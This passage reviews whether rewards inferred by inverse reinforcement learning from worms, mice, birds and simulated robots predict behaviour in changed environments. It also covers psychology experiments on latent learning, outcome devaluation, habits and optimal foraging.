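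A worm can't tell where it is on the plate, so Yamaguchi and colleagues described its state by the temperature it feels and how fast that temperature is changing. They assumed that a worm tends to keep going in the same direction and pays a cost for steering away from it. If p(s′ | s) is the probability of reaching state s′ from s without steering, the best behavior is

π(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s)·exp(v(s′)) / Σ p(y | s)·exp(v(y)), with the sum running over next states y.

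The value v(s) is the total reward the worm can expect from state s onward, minus the penalty for steering. For example, suppose that without steering, a worm is equally likely to get slightly warmer or slightly cooler. If the warmer state's value is higher by 1, the worm will steer so that it gets warmer 73% of the time.

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the values that made the recorded movements most likely, with a penalty for large differences between similar states. A steady 20°C had the highest value. Below 20°C, warming was more valuable than cooling, and above 20°C the reverse was true.

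To test the model, the researchers divided the recordings into nine equal parts, fitted the model to eight and predicted the ninth, repeating this for each part. The model predicted the withheld movements better than one that used temperature but not its rate of change (p = 0.0002). But the simpler model was also an inferred value function, so this comparison is better evidence about what worms sense than about whether they have a goal.

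They don't report withholding any of the three gradients from fitting. Doing so would have been a fairly mild test, because the gradients covered different temperatures but had about the same steepness, 0.45°C per centimeter. The same turn therefore changed the rate of warming by about the same amount on each plate. A steeper gradient would change the dynamics, because each turn would have a larger effect on that rate.

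In another check, Yamaguchi and colleagues used the fitted values to simulate worms that started at 15, 20 and 25°C, whereas the real worms had started at 17, 20 and 23°C. Most of the 100 simulated worms ended up near 20°C, so the model's many small steps could add up to the right overall behavior. However, the recordings already covered temperatures from 14 to 26°C, and a fitted policy with the same inputs could also have been run from 15 or 25°C. The researchers compared the simulations with the general habits of fed worms, not with real worms released at those temperatures.

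These simulations also made no use of the reward itself. Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated the values first and then calculated the reward from them:

r(s) = v(s) − ln Σ p(s′ | s)·exp(v(s′)).

The values depend on the original dynamics, so to predict what worms would do on a plate with a steeper gradient, an observer would keep the reward r, substitute the new dynamics p, and solve for new values. Comparing that prediction with the worms' behavior would test whether the reward transfers. A more recent method for mice, described in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), also calculates the reward after fitting a model of behavior. A reward calculated this way can't improve predictions in the original environment, so it could only help predict behavior in new ones.

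### Worms that crawl in circles

At temperatures well away from 20°C, the fitted values also favored keeping the temperature steady. Yamaguchi and colleagues link this to *isothermal tracking*, in which worms crawl along a line of constant temperature. Earlier researchers had seen it on plates where the temperature changes outward from the center, on which worms often crawl in circles. A worm that values a steady temperature should follow such a line whatever its shape, so the values fitted on straight gradients imply that worms would crawl in circles on round ones.

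This is the closest the study comes to a prediction about a different environment. But Yamaguchi and colleagues already knew about the circles, and they don't report simulating worms on a round gradient or comparing simulated tracks with real ones. A policy such as "turn back when the temperature starts to change" would also produce circles. Some of the apparent preference for steady temperature may also come from pauses, since the temperature is steady for a worm that isn't moving. The researchers compared the real data with 1,000 shuffled datasets and found that the pattern was very unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't rule out the other explanations.

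Worms engineered to lack AFD neurons, which respond to the rate of temperature change, provide better evidence that the model captures something real. These worms moved toward the cold, and their fitted values no longer depended on that rate. Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted new values to these worms, so this isn't a successful prediction either, but it does connect the model's dependence on that rate to known sensory neurons.

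### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

Several teams have applied IRL to the same mouse recordings, from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg et al., 2021). Ten thirsty mice spent 7 hours in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. One end point supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. Ten other mice were not thirsty, and their maze had no water. Mice spent about 90% of their time in the maze exploring, even long after they had learned the way to the water.

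A single fixed reward can't easily describe a mouse that wants water first and its home cage later. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, published in 2022, therefore let the reward change over time. They assumed a few *goal maps*, each of which gives every place in the maze a reward, and combined them with weights that drift slowly:

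rₜ(s) = Σ αₖ(t)·uₖ(s), with the sum running over goal maps k.

Here uₖ(s) is the reward for place s on map k, and αₖ(t) is the weight of that map t seconds into the run. The researchers selected 200 similar runs by the thirsty mice, fitted the model to 160 and tested it on the other 40. They found a "water" map and a "home" map for these mice, and after about 6 seconds the reward for being home overtook the reward for being at the water. For the other mice, they found a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded many places in the maze.

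This model predicted the withheld runs much better than two IRL methods with fixed rewards. Thirsty mice reached the water in 199 of 200 real runs. Simulated mice reached it in 191 of 200 runs with this model and in none with the fixed-reward methods.

However, the weights depend on the time since the run began, not on whether the mouse has had a drink. Suppose an experimenter blocks the usual route, so that reaching the water takes 12 seconds. If the weights stayed the same, the reward for home would exceed the reward for water when the mouse was halfway there. The model could therefore predict that the mouse gives up, although a thirsty mouse would presumably keep going. The timing of the switch partly reflects the length of the old route, much as a shaped reward can depend on the old dynamics.

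### Rewards that switch

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, argued that animals switch abruptly between goals instead of drifting from one to another. Their model has several *intentions*, each with its own reward, and a fixed probability of switching from any intention to any other. It predicted behavior in the labyrinth better than the model with drifting weights.

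This model gives each action in each place its own reward, so it is much more flexible than one that rewards only places. When the model has only one intention, Zhu and colleagues can calculate a reward whose softmax choices match the recorded choice frequencies exactly. In the original maze, such a reward therefore predicts essentially the same behavior as a cloned policy.

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, introduced SWIRL, a method that adds two kinds of memory. The probability of switching intentions depends on where the mouse is, and the reward can depend on where it has just been. The researchers divided the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps, fitted the model to 80% of them, and identified intentions to seek water, go home and explore. Both kinds of memory improved predictions of the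 remaining 20%.

The reward inferred for the explore intention depends on the mouse's history. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mouse already at the water got 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while a mouse arriving from elsewhere got 0.7. Ke and colleagues point out that this makes sense because the port gives no water for 90 seconds after a drink.

But then the reward includes a rule of the old environment. If an experimenter let the water flow continuously, a mouse following this reward would still leave, even if it was still thirsty and had good reason to stay. A more transferable model might reward drinking and treat the 90-second wait as part of the environment's dynamics.

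### Do more rewards explain more?

There is a good case for switching rewards, since thirst and tiredness change over a night and different methods have found similar intentions in these mice. *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jha, Geadah and Pillow, 2024) fitted a separate model to each of the ten thirsty mice and found a water-seeking intention in all of them. For most mice, adding intentions beyond about three did not improve predictions of withheld behavior.

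Ke and colleagues also note that their model was given no information about where the water or home was. Even so, visits to the water usually came near the end of a stretch that the model had assigned to the water intention. This is some evidence that the intentions are more than arbitrary labels, although the model learned from the same paths that led the mice to the water.

Ke and colleagues also made a rare direct comparison between SWIRL and a policy fitted without rewards. They used recordings of mice in an empty arena, described as sequences of nine common movements such as walking, sniffing and grooming. Like SWIRL, the other model switched between hidden modes, but in each mode it learned only how likely each movement was to follow another. All versions of SWIRL predicted withheld sequences better than this model did.

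This suggests that it can help to assume a reward even when the environment doesn't change. However, the competing model can represent any pattern of movements that the simplest version of SWIRL can, so SWIRL's advantage probably comes from how it learns from limited data. It is also still unknown whether the rewards would predict what the mice do after a change to the arena.

The experimenters had also recorded the arena mice's levels of dopamine, a brain chemical that often varies with reward, so there was an independent check on the inferred rewards. For the five intentions, the correlations between inferred rewards and dopamine levels ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. This gives moderate support to some of the rewards and almost none to others.

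The two-route animal shows how switching between intentions can let a model fit more behavior without explaining it. Suppose the animal has one intention that rewards entering the short corridor and another that rewards entering the long one. If the first is active on 88% of runs, the model fits the behavior in the original maze. If the animal takes the short corridor on only 12% of runs after the gate is added, the model can fit that too by making the first intention active on 12% of runs. The two rewards stay the same, but they didn't predict the new behavior. An observer therefore has to fix both the rewards and the rule for switching before the test.

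*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses an even more flexible switching rule, in which a small neural network infers a mouse's current intention from its history. On the labyrinth data, the average log-likelihood of withheld behavior rose from −0.87 with one intention to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. These correspond to typical probabilities of 42%, 52% and 59% for the action the mouse took.

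Sheng and colleagues nevertheless chose three intentions, partly because additional ones split the behavior into pieces that are hard to name. This is reasonable for describing behavior, but it means predictive success didn't settle how many goals the mice had.

These scores are also problematic as forecasts because the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse is taking at that step. Suppose the mouse always turns left under one intention and always turns right under another. A network given the turn as input can select the matching intention and assign every choice a probability of 100% without forecasting any of them. The scores may therefore partly measure how well the model sorts actions after the fact.

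The table compares the tests described so far. In every test, the withheld data came from the same environment as the data used for fitting.

| Animals and data | Form of the reward | Main comparison | Withheld data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms on three temperature gradients | Fixed, from values for temperature and its rate of change | Values for temperature only | Each ninth of the recordings in turn |
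| Mice in the labyrinth, about 200 short runs per group | Goal maps with drifting weights | Fixed rewards and a random policy | 20% of runs |
| Thirsty mice in the labyrinth, 238 long stretches | Switching, with memory of the last place | Fixed rewards and simpler switching | 20% of stretches |
| Mice in an empty arena, 159 sequences | Switching | Switching policies without rewards | 20% of sequences |
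| Thirsty mice in the labyrinth, 238 long stretches | Switching controlled by a neural network | Fixed rewards and SWIRL | Each fifth of the stretches in turn |

In the labyrinth, IRL models were compared mainly with other IRL models or a random policy. Rosenberg and colleagues had already fitted models that predict a mouse's choices. The best of these left about 1.24 bits of uncertainty per decision, compared with 1.58 bits for a choice among three equally likely directions. They offered the 1.24 figure as a benchmark for later models, and testing the IRL models on the same decisions would show whether the inferred rewards improve on it.

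### Hunting, learning and migrating

In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied IRL to two more varied tasks. Mice catching crickets switched between a few objectives during each hunt. As mice learned a labyrinth with cues, the inferred rewards changed gradually. On both tasks, the models predicted withheld actions and generated long stretches of behavior that resembled the animals' performance in key respects.

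Generating behavior is harder than predicting one action at a time, because an early mistake can lead the simulated mouse somewhere a real one wouldn't go. A good fitted policy could still generate realistic behavior in a familiar environment. In the learning task, a mouse may want the same thing throughout and only gradually discover what the cues mean. A model that assumes the mouse always understands the maze, instead of estimating its beliefs, would have to explain its improvement by a change in reward.

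Researchers have also inferred rewards for animals in larger or more open spaces. Ke and colleagues summarize a 2018 study by Hirakawa and colleagues, who used the recorded routes of shearwaters, a kind of seabird, to infer which features of the environment the birds prefer. The inferred rewards differed between males and females, which took different migration routes. The inferred preferences could in principle predict routes over unfamiliar sea, but finding a difference between the sexes on known routes doesn't test this.

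Ke and colleagues describe other studies that inferred rewards from pigeons flying in flocks and from rats in a square arena. The pigeon model reproduced the flocks' behavior. This kind of check is useful, but it tests only the model's fit if the flock flies under the same conditions the reward was inferred from. The rats' reward maps changed after training, and a reward inferred before such a change can't be expected to predict what the animal does later.

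### People who knew their objective

An animal can't confirm that an inferred objective is correct, but a person can follow instructions to pursue a particular one. Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, used this to check their method. Two monkeys and 18 people moved a hand from side to side to keep an unstable cursor on a screen for 6 seconds. The cursor's velocity was

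velocity = λ(x + p),

where x is the cursor's position, p is the hand's position, and λ sets the difficulty. Suppose the cursor is 3 cm to the right of center and λ is 2. If the hand is 3 cm to the left, the cursor stays still. If the hand is 4 cm to the left, the cursor moves back toward the center at 2 cm per second.

Either response can keep the cursor on the screen, but someone who wants to keep it centered will bring it back, while someone who wants to keep it still can leave it where it is. Sadeghi and colleagues simulated both objectives at several levels of difficulty to see how the movements differ. They then used these differences to identify the objective of people they had told to pursue one or the other. They applied the method to the monkeys only after this check.

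Unlike the worm and mouse studies, this one includes cases in which the experimenters had good reason to know the right answer. Changing λ also changes the dynamics, so the simulations show what each objective implies in more than one environment. However, identifying an objective doesn't test whether an objective inferred at one difficulty predicts behavior at another. The method also chooses between only two objectives, both specified in advance. Results from people following instructions can show that the method distinguishes these two objectives, but not that a monkey is pursuing either of them.

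## What do animals do when the environment changes after training?

Decades before anyone proposed IRL, psychologists trained animals in one environment, changed it, and recorded what the animals did next. They made rats hungry, assumed that the rats wanted food, and checked whether that goal or a stored response correctly predicted what the rats did after the change. These experiments test whether knowing an animal's goal helps to predict its behavior, but not whether an observer could have inferred the goal, because the experimenters assumed it from the start.

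### Food at the end of a familiar maze

In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik let three groups of hungry rats run through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onward.

The run on day 12 is the most informative. If rats learn only when a reward strengthens the responses that led to it, the third group should improve slowly. Suppose each rewarded run closes 10% of the remaining gap between a rat's performance and a perfect run. By day 12 the always-fed rats had made eleven rewarded runs, which would close 69% of the gap. The third group had made only one, which would close 10%. But if the rats had learned the layout while wandering unrewarded, they could use that knowledge as soon as they had food to run for.

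Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data, reports that from day 12 on, the third group did as well as the always-fed rats. Tolman called this *latent learning*, because the rats did not show what they knew until they had a reason to use it.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the rats learned their responses only through reward. It is weaker evidence that they planned a route, because the food changed the value of an outcome but not the corridors. Rats that had learned a successor representation while exploring could also have passed the test.

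### Starting from the opposite arm

Changing where an animal starts can show whether it is pursuing a goal or repeating a stored turn. Suppose a rat always starts at the south end of a cross-shaped maze and finds food in the east arm, so it learns to turn right at the center. If an experimenter then starts it at the north end, it should turn left if it wants to reach the place where the food was, but it will end up in the west arm if it has stored a right turn.

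Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate Nucleus with Lidocaine*, trained rats in a maze like this, with four trials a day for 14 days. On day 8, and on day 16 after training had ended, they gave each rat one trial from the opposite arm. Three minutes before that trial, they injected either harmless saline or lidocaine, an anesthetic that temporarily silences brain cells. The lidocaine went into either the hippocampus, which helps animals remember places, or the caudate nucleus, which is involved in learning movements.

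| Injection before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Went to the food's old place | Made the old turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Made the old turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the food's old place | Went to the food's old place |

For the saline rats, a reward for reaching the food's location correctly predicts the choice on day 8 but not on day 16, while a fitted policy of turning right does the reverse. The ordinary training trials could have looked the same in both weeks, because both descriptions lead to the same arm from the usual start.

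On day 16, the rats with a silenced caudate nucleus still went to the place where the food had been, even though they had trained just as long as the others. Packard and McGaugh conclude that the rats' knowledge of the place had survived the extra training and that the stored turn had overridden it. So an animal that fails a cross-environment test may still know how to reach its goal.

A rat doesn't need much of a goal to go to the right place either. It could follow the rule "approach the arm next to the window", which is also a stored response, but one triggered by a landmark. The room around the maze had visual landmarks, and Packard and McGaugh's claim that rats learn places faster than turns is limited to such rooms. A rat following the window rule would presumably approach the same arm even if it no longer wanted the food.

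### Making the food unwanted

In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a test called *outcome devaluation*, which changes what the animal wants. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter either feeds it pellets until it is full or makes it sick after it eats them. The rat then goes back to the lever, and the experimenter counts its presses.

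During this last stage, pressing the lever produces no pellets. If it did, a rat with only a stored response could press, taste the unpleasant pellet, and learn to press less, so the experimenter could not infer from a drop in pressing what the rat had expected. Without pellets, the rat can adjust only by combining two things it already knows, that pressing produced pellets and that it no longer wants them.

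Rats also press less because the pellets have stopped coming, so the experimenter needs a comparison group. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) uses control rats that get the same pellets and the same nausea-inducing drug, but on separate days, so they don't learn to dislike the pellets. If the rats are pursuing a goal, those with the aversion should press less than the controls. If they are repeating a stored response, which researchers call a *habit*, the two groups should press equally often.

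Adams published the best-known comparison of short and long training in 1982. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed the lever less after the devaluation, as expected if their goal was to get the pellets. Rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as their controls, even though they would no longer eat the pellets.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) simulated this change in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, with food worth 1 during training and −1 after the experimenter pairs it with poison. An agent that predicts the outcome of pressing the lever finds that the food is now worth −1 and stops pressing. An agent that has only a stored value for pressing still values it at close to 1, and nothing in the test reveals that the food is now bad.

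Their model also gives a reason for the shift. Planning ahead takes time, so it is worthwhile only when it is likely to improve the choice. Early in training, the stored values are unreliable, so the agent plans. After long training in a stable environment, planning would almost always confirm the stored choice, so the agent stops planning.

Devaluation rules out the window rule. But like the latent-learning study, it doesn't test whether a rat could have handled a change in dynamics, such as a lever that suddenly worked differently.

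### More training doesn't always produce a habit

Rats don't reliably show the shift Adams found. Rescorla and Colwill did not find it in their 1985 paper, *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, and the review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many other studies haven't either. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals that had pressed for alcohol over at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they had just been given some. Some of the rats became less sensitive to devaluation over time, while others became more sensitive.

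The order can also be reversed, with behavior becoming goal-directed only after more training. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* tested rats after 2, 8 and 16 sessions, and only the rats with 16 sessions adjusted to the devaluation. An observer who assumed that behavior always starts out goal-directed would have predicted the opposite.

Bouton's experiments suggest that habit formation depends on how predictable the reward is, as well as on the amount of training. In one series, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was on, and about half the tones ended without a pellet. After as many as 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still adjusted to devaluation. Rats that can press freely throughout a session may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. A habit did develop when Bouton and colleagues made every tone bring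 at least one pellet while keeping the total number of rewards the same. Bouton proposes that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. This explanation is probably incomplete, because rats that responded to a lever sliding into the box formed habits whether or not the reward was certain.

### Five failures in people

The evidence that long training produces habits in people used to come from a single experiment. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for snacks over one day or three, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The one-day group then pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

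De Wit and colleagues failed to produce the same shift in any of five experiments. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist. Some practiced each response twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participants. The longer practice did not make people more likely to press for the disconnected wrist.

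Two of the five were close copies of Tricomi's experiment. The table shows how much people's pressing rate changed between training and test, in presses per second.

| Experiment | Training | Average presses in training | Snack still wanted | Snack eaten until unwanted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1 day | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 | 0.66 |
| First copy | 3 days | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 | 0.84 |
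| Second copy | 1 day | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.10 | 1.41 |
| Second copy | 3 days | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 | 1.39 |

If thousands of extra presses had created a habit, the last column should be much smaller after three days than after one, but it wasn't in either experiment. The two replications had 64 and 51 participants, more than the original's 31.

Later teams found the same null result but interpreted it differently. Eva Pool and colleagues ran the experiment at several sites, and Rani Gera and colleagues ran it with participants in a brain scanner. Both teams found that the length of training made no difference and that most participants in either group hardly adjusted their pressing. They concluded that the task creates habits within a single day.

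Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full can collect popcorn for later, or think that a higher total will look better to the experimenter. They repeated the experiment with money and made one of the two outcomes a loss after training. Among 107 students, three days of training again produced no more habit than one. Most people adjusted this time. The more responsive cluster included 56% of those trained for one day and 77% of those trained for three, the opposite of what we would expect if more training strengthened the habit.

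People who still rated the devalued outcome as relatively pleasant tended to adjust less (a correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalyzed the two earlier datasets and found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also cut back their pressing less. This link was clear in Gera's data and barely significant in Pool's. The drop in people's hunger did not predict their pressing.

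Inferring a habit from persistence is therefore risky, because an observer who is wrong about what a person currently wants will mistake goal-directed pressing for a habit. These correlations are modest and come from analyses that the team had not preregistered, so some of the persistent pressing may still have been habitual.

Habits might be hard to find in the laboratory because people have time to override them. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people had to switch between two sets of practiced responses. Those with extra training on one set were more biased toward it when they answered in about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone when they took two and a half to three seconds. However, *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) reported different results for a devaluation test than for a test that changed which response was correct, so hurrying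 people doesn't expose habits in every task.

### When the change itself switches off a habit

Bouton explains de Wit's failures differently, suggesting that people may have formed habits that some detail of the procedure then switched off. His experiments with rats give some support for this. In one, rats pressed a lever for food pellets until devaluing the pellets no longer affected their pressing. Just before the test, some of the rats were unexpectedly given a different, irrelevant food to eat for half an hour. Those rats pressed less for the devalued pellet, as if they were pursuing a goal again.

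Moving rats to a different box had a similar effect. Bouton and Steinfeld trained rats extensively in one box, then made the pellets unpleasant for some of them, both there and in a second box with a different smell, look and feel. The rats with the aversion kept pressing out of habit in the training box, but pressed less than the controls in the second box. Like the rats with a silenced caudate nucleus, they still had the knowledge they needed to act on their goal.

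This complicates the cross-environment test, because changing the environment can also change how the animal chooses. If a new gate has an unfamiliar smell, an animal that had been acting out of habit may start planning again. The reward model might then predict the animal's behavior correctly, but that would not show that the animal had been planning in the original maze. An experimenter who wants to know how the animal normally chooses should make the change as inconspicuous as possible while still letting the animal learn about it.

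Suppose the two-route animal plans on a fraction w of its runs and otherwise repeats its stored 88%. In the original maze it takes the short route 88% of the time whatever w is. Once it knows about the gate, the predicted share is

w × 12% + (1 − w) × 88%.

If w is 0.9 early in training, the animal should take the short route on about 20% of runs. If w has fallen to 0.2 after hundreds more runs, the animal should take that route on about 73%. The reward and the sensitivity stay the same, but the better description of the animal changes from a goal to a stored response.

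The observer could estimate w by devaluing the food for some similarly trained animals before the gate goes in. The observer could also record how long each animal has trained and how predictable its rewards were. The findings that some rats became more sensitive with training are a good reason to measure w instead of assuming it falls.

### What a forager maximizes

Biologists who study how animals search for food have their own version of a reward function, called a *currency*. It is the quantity they assume an animal maximizes, such as energy gained per minute. They work out the best behavior from the currency and the animal's constraints, such as travel times. Natural selection, learning or both act as the planner.

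In 1976 Eric Charnov used this approach to predict when an animal should leave a patch of food that is running out. His *marginal value theorem* says that it should leave when its rate of finding food there drops to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel. If an animal finds g(t) units of food in t seconds and takes τ seconds to reach the next patch, it should choose t to maximize

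g(t) / (τ + t).

For example, let g(t) = 10√t, so the food gets harder to find the longer the animal stays. The best time to stay then equals the travel time. With 4 seconds of travel, the animal should stay for 4 seconds and will collect 2.5 units per second. With 16 seconds of travel, it should stay for 16 seconds and will collect 1.25 units per second. An animal that had stored a 4-second stay and still used it with 16 seconds of travel would collect only 1 unit per second.

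Richard Cowie tested this in 1977 with great tits, a small woodland bird. The birds searched for bits of mealworm in pots of sawdust on artificial trees. Cowie covered the pots with lids that were either easy or hard to remove, which changed how long a bird took to get from one patch to the next. If the birds stayed in each patch for a fixed time, the lids would not affect how long they stayed. They stayed longer when the lids were hard to remove, by about as much as the theorem predicts, and the match improved when Cowie included the energy the birds spent.

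The currency that Cowie had assumed in advance successfully predicted behavior across environments. The birds didn't need to calculate anything for this to happen. A bird could follow the rule "leave when food comes more slowly than it has on average lately", which would automatically make it stay longer when travel took longer. The currency would then explain why the rule works well, much as a designer's goal explains why a thermostat is built the way it is.

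Foraging studies can also compare one currency with another, which brings them closer to inferring a reward. Honeybees often fly home before their crop, the sac in which they carry nectar, is full. Paul Schmid-Hempel, Alejandro Kacelnik and Alasdair Houston (1985) compared two explanations. Both include the fact that a heavier bee uses more energy to fly:

net rate = (energy gained − energy spent) / time

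efficiency = (energy gained − energy spent) / energy spent.

Suppose a bee collects 50 units of energy in a half load, using 5 units and 100 seconds, and 100 units in a full load, using 12 units and 150 seconds. The net rate is 0.45 units per second for the half load and 0.59 for the full one, so a bee that maximizes its net rate should collect a full load. The efficiency, or net energy gained per unit used, is 9 for the half load and 7.3 for the full one, so a bee that maximizes efficiency should leave with a half load.

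The researchers varied how long bees had to fly between artificial flowers. Efficiency predicted the bees' loads better than net rate did. They suggest that efficiency makes sense as the currency because flying wears worker bees out, which may limit how much a bee can fly in its lifetime. Varying the flights helped distinguish between currencies, since fewer can explain how the load changes with distance than can explain a single partly filled crop. A stronger test would use efficiency to predict something else about the bees, such as which of two flower patches they visit.

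Other foraging predictions have done worse. In the classical prey model, an animal should ignore poor prey when good prey are common enough. Suppose a large worm gives 10 units of energy and takes 5 seconds to eat, while a small one gives 2 units and takes 4 seconds. If a bird takes 5 seconds on average to find a large worm, it gains 1 unit per second by eating only large worms, so it should skip the small ones, which give 0.5 units per second of eating. If large worms take 45 seconds to find, eating only those gives 0.2 units per second, so the bird should eat both.

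Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, sent two types of mealworm past great tits on a conveyor belt at four rates, in random order so that the birds couldn't predict the next one. In 95% of cases the birds ate the more profitable type when it came. In 77% of cases the birds' treatment of the less profitable type was statistically indistinguishable from attacking every mealworm, a policy a bird can follow without maximizing any currency.

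*State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) surveyed 26 studies and found that many tests support the direction of the theorem's predictions, but that foragers tend to stay in patches longer than it predicts. If the animals were just imprecise, they should leave too early about as often as too late. Nonacs suspects the mismatch comes from the theorem's assumption that only the net rate of energy intake matters. An animal may also need to avoid predators or keep up its reserves, and it can then do better by staying longer.

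## When an inferred reward fails to transfer, was the reward wrong?

Suppose the two-route animal has had time to learn about the gate. The reward model predicts that the animal will take the short route on 12% of runs, but it takes that route on 50%. The mistake could be in the inferred reward, the assumed planner, the observer's view of what the animal believes, or the assumption that the animal still wants the same things.

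Any of four explanations could account for the animal choosing the short corridor exactly 50% of the time after the gate goes in. The animal might like the corridor for its own sake. If entering it has a reward of 1 and each step has a reward of −0.5, the log odds of choosing it are 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 before the gate goes in, when it saves two steps, and 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 afterwards, when it adds two. The inferred reward might instead be right and the assumed planner wrong, if the animal plans on half its runs and repeats its old habit on the rest. The animal might mistakenly believe that the gate is shut only half the time. Or its wants may have changed, so that it no longer minds extra steps.

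The observer can separate these explanations by working out what each one predicts in further tests.

| Explanation of the 50% | Gate removed | Delay raised from 4 steps to 8 | 4-step delay, after many forced waits at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the short corridor | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| Plans on only half its runs | 88% | 44% | 50% |
| Believes the gate is shut half the time | 88% | 12% | 12% |
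| No longer minds extra steps | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the animal returns to 88% when the experimenter removes the gate, its wants probably haven't changed. The longer delay tests for a habit, because an animal that acts from habit on half its runs can't drop below 44%, which is half its old rate. Forced waits would correct a mistaken belief but wouldn't stop the animal from liking the corridor.

An animal that had started choosing at random would also score 50% in every column. To rule this out, the experimenter could offer the animal food in one arm and nothing in another arm of the same length. An animal that has only stopped minding steps will still go to the food.

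Several causes of a failed transfer can act at once in a real animal, and researchers have no known answer to check their conclusions against. Artificial agents are useful for checking such tests because the experimenter chose their training reward.

### Restricting the reward to states

An influential early attempt to infer transferable rewards in complex environments is *adversarial IRL*, from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It trains a policy to imitate an expert, and a classifier to tell the expert's moves from the policy's. The classifier's estimate that a move came from the expert is

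D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where f is a learned score for the move and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy would make it. The policy then trains on the reward f − ln π(a | s), the classifier trains on the policy's new moves, and the cycle repeats.

Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier can do no better than chance, so D is ½ and f equals ln π(a | s). If f can depend freely on states and actions, it becomes the log of the expert's policy. Like the reward from Rolland and colleagues' formula, it fits the expert's behavior perfectly but only restates it.

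Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function h absorbs the shaping terms, and the observer discards h when the environment changes. The remaining term, g, depends only on the state, so it can't reward pressing L independently of what happens next. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, a state-only reward that gives the right policy in one environment also gives the right policy under all other dynamics.

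The proof requires all of the environment's states to be linked, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. The result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that transfer can fail, because it excludes most rewards by assumption.

In one test, a point had to move through a small maze, going around the left side of a wall during training and around the right side in the new maze. Only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward consistently led to the goal. With other methods, the new policy moved the point toward the old path, which was now blocked.

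In another test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run forward, then the experimenters shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward turned the body to face forward and crawled with the back legs, scoring 130.3. A copied policy scored −58.8, although the copying method had scored slightly higher than adversarial IRL on the normal body (1,358.7 against 1,238.6).

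A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5 with the disabled legs, so the inferred reward transferred only partly. Fu and colleagues used the same training algorithm for both rewards, which makes a weak planner an unlikely explanation for the gap.

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) attributes the failure to using a reward that depends only on the state. Rewards for walking robots usually include a penalty for violent movements, which a state-only reward can't represent. In the paper's own test with disabled front legs, the robot trained on a state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over.

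One proposed method lets the reward depend on actions. To keep the policy from copying the demonstrations too narrowly, the method also trains it to seek *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens next. The table gives the scores of new policies trained in the changed environments (higher is better).

| Reward used for training | Maze with moved wall | Robot with disabled legs |
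|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 | 432.66 |
| Inferred with empowerment, states and actions | −7.01 | 348.43 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | −8.07 | 175.51 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | −19.28 | 46.12 |

Restricting the reward to states therefore helps when it removes a policy disguised as a reward, but hurts when it removes a real penalty on actions. Fu and colleagues' results on an unchanged two-legged runner also suggest this, since the restriction cut the score from 1,839.8 to 891.9. The restriction would also give the wrong reward for an agent that really did like pressing L.

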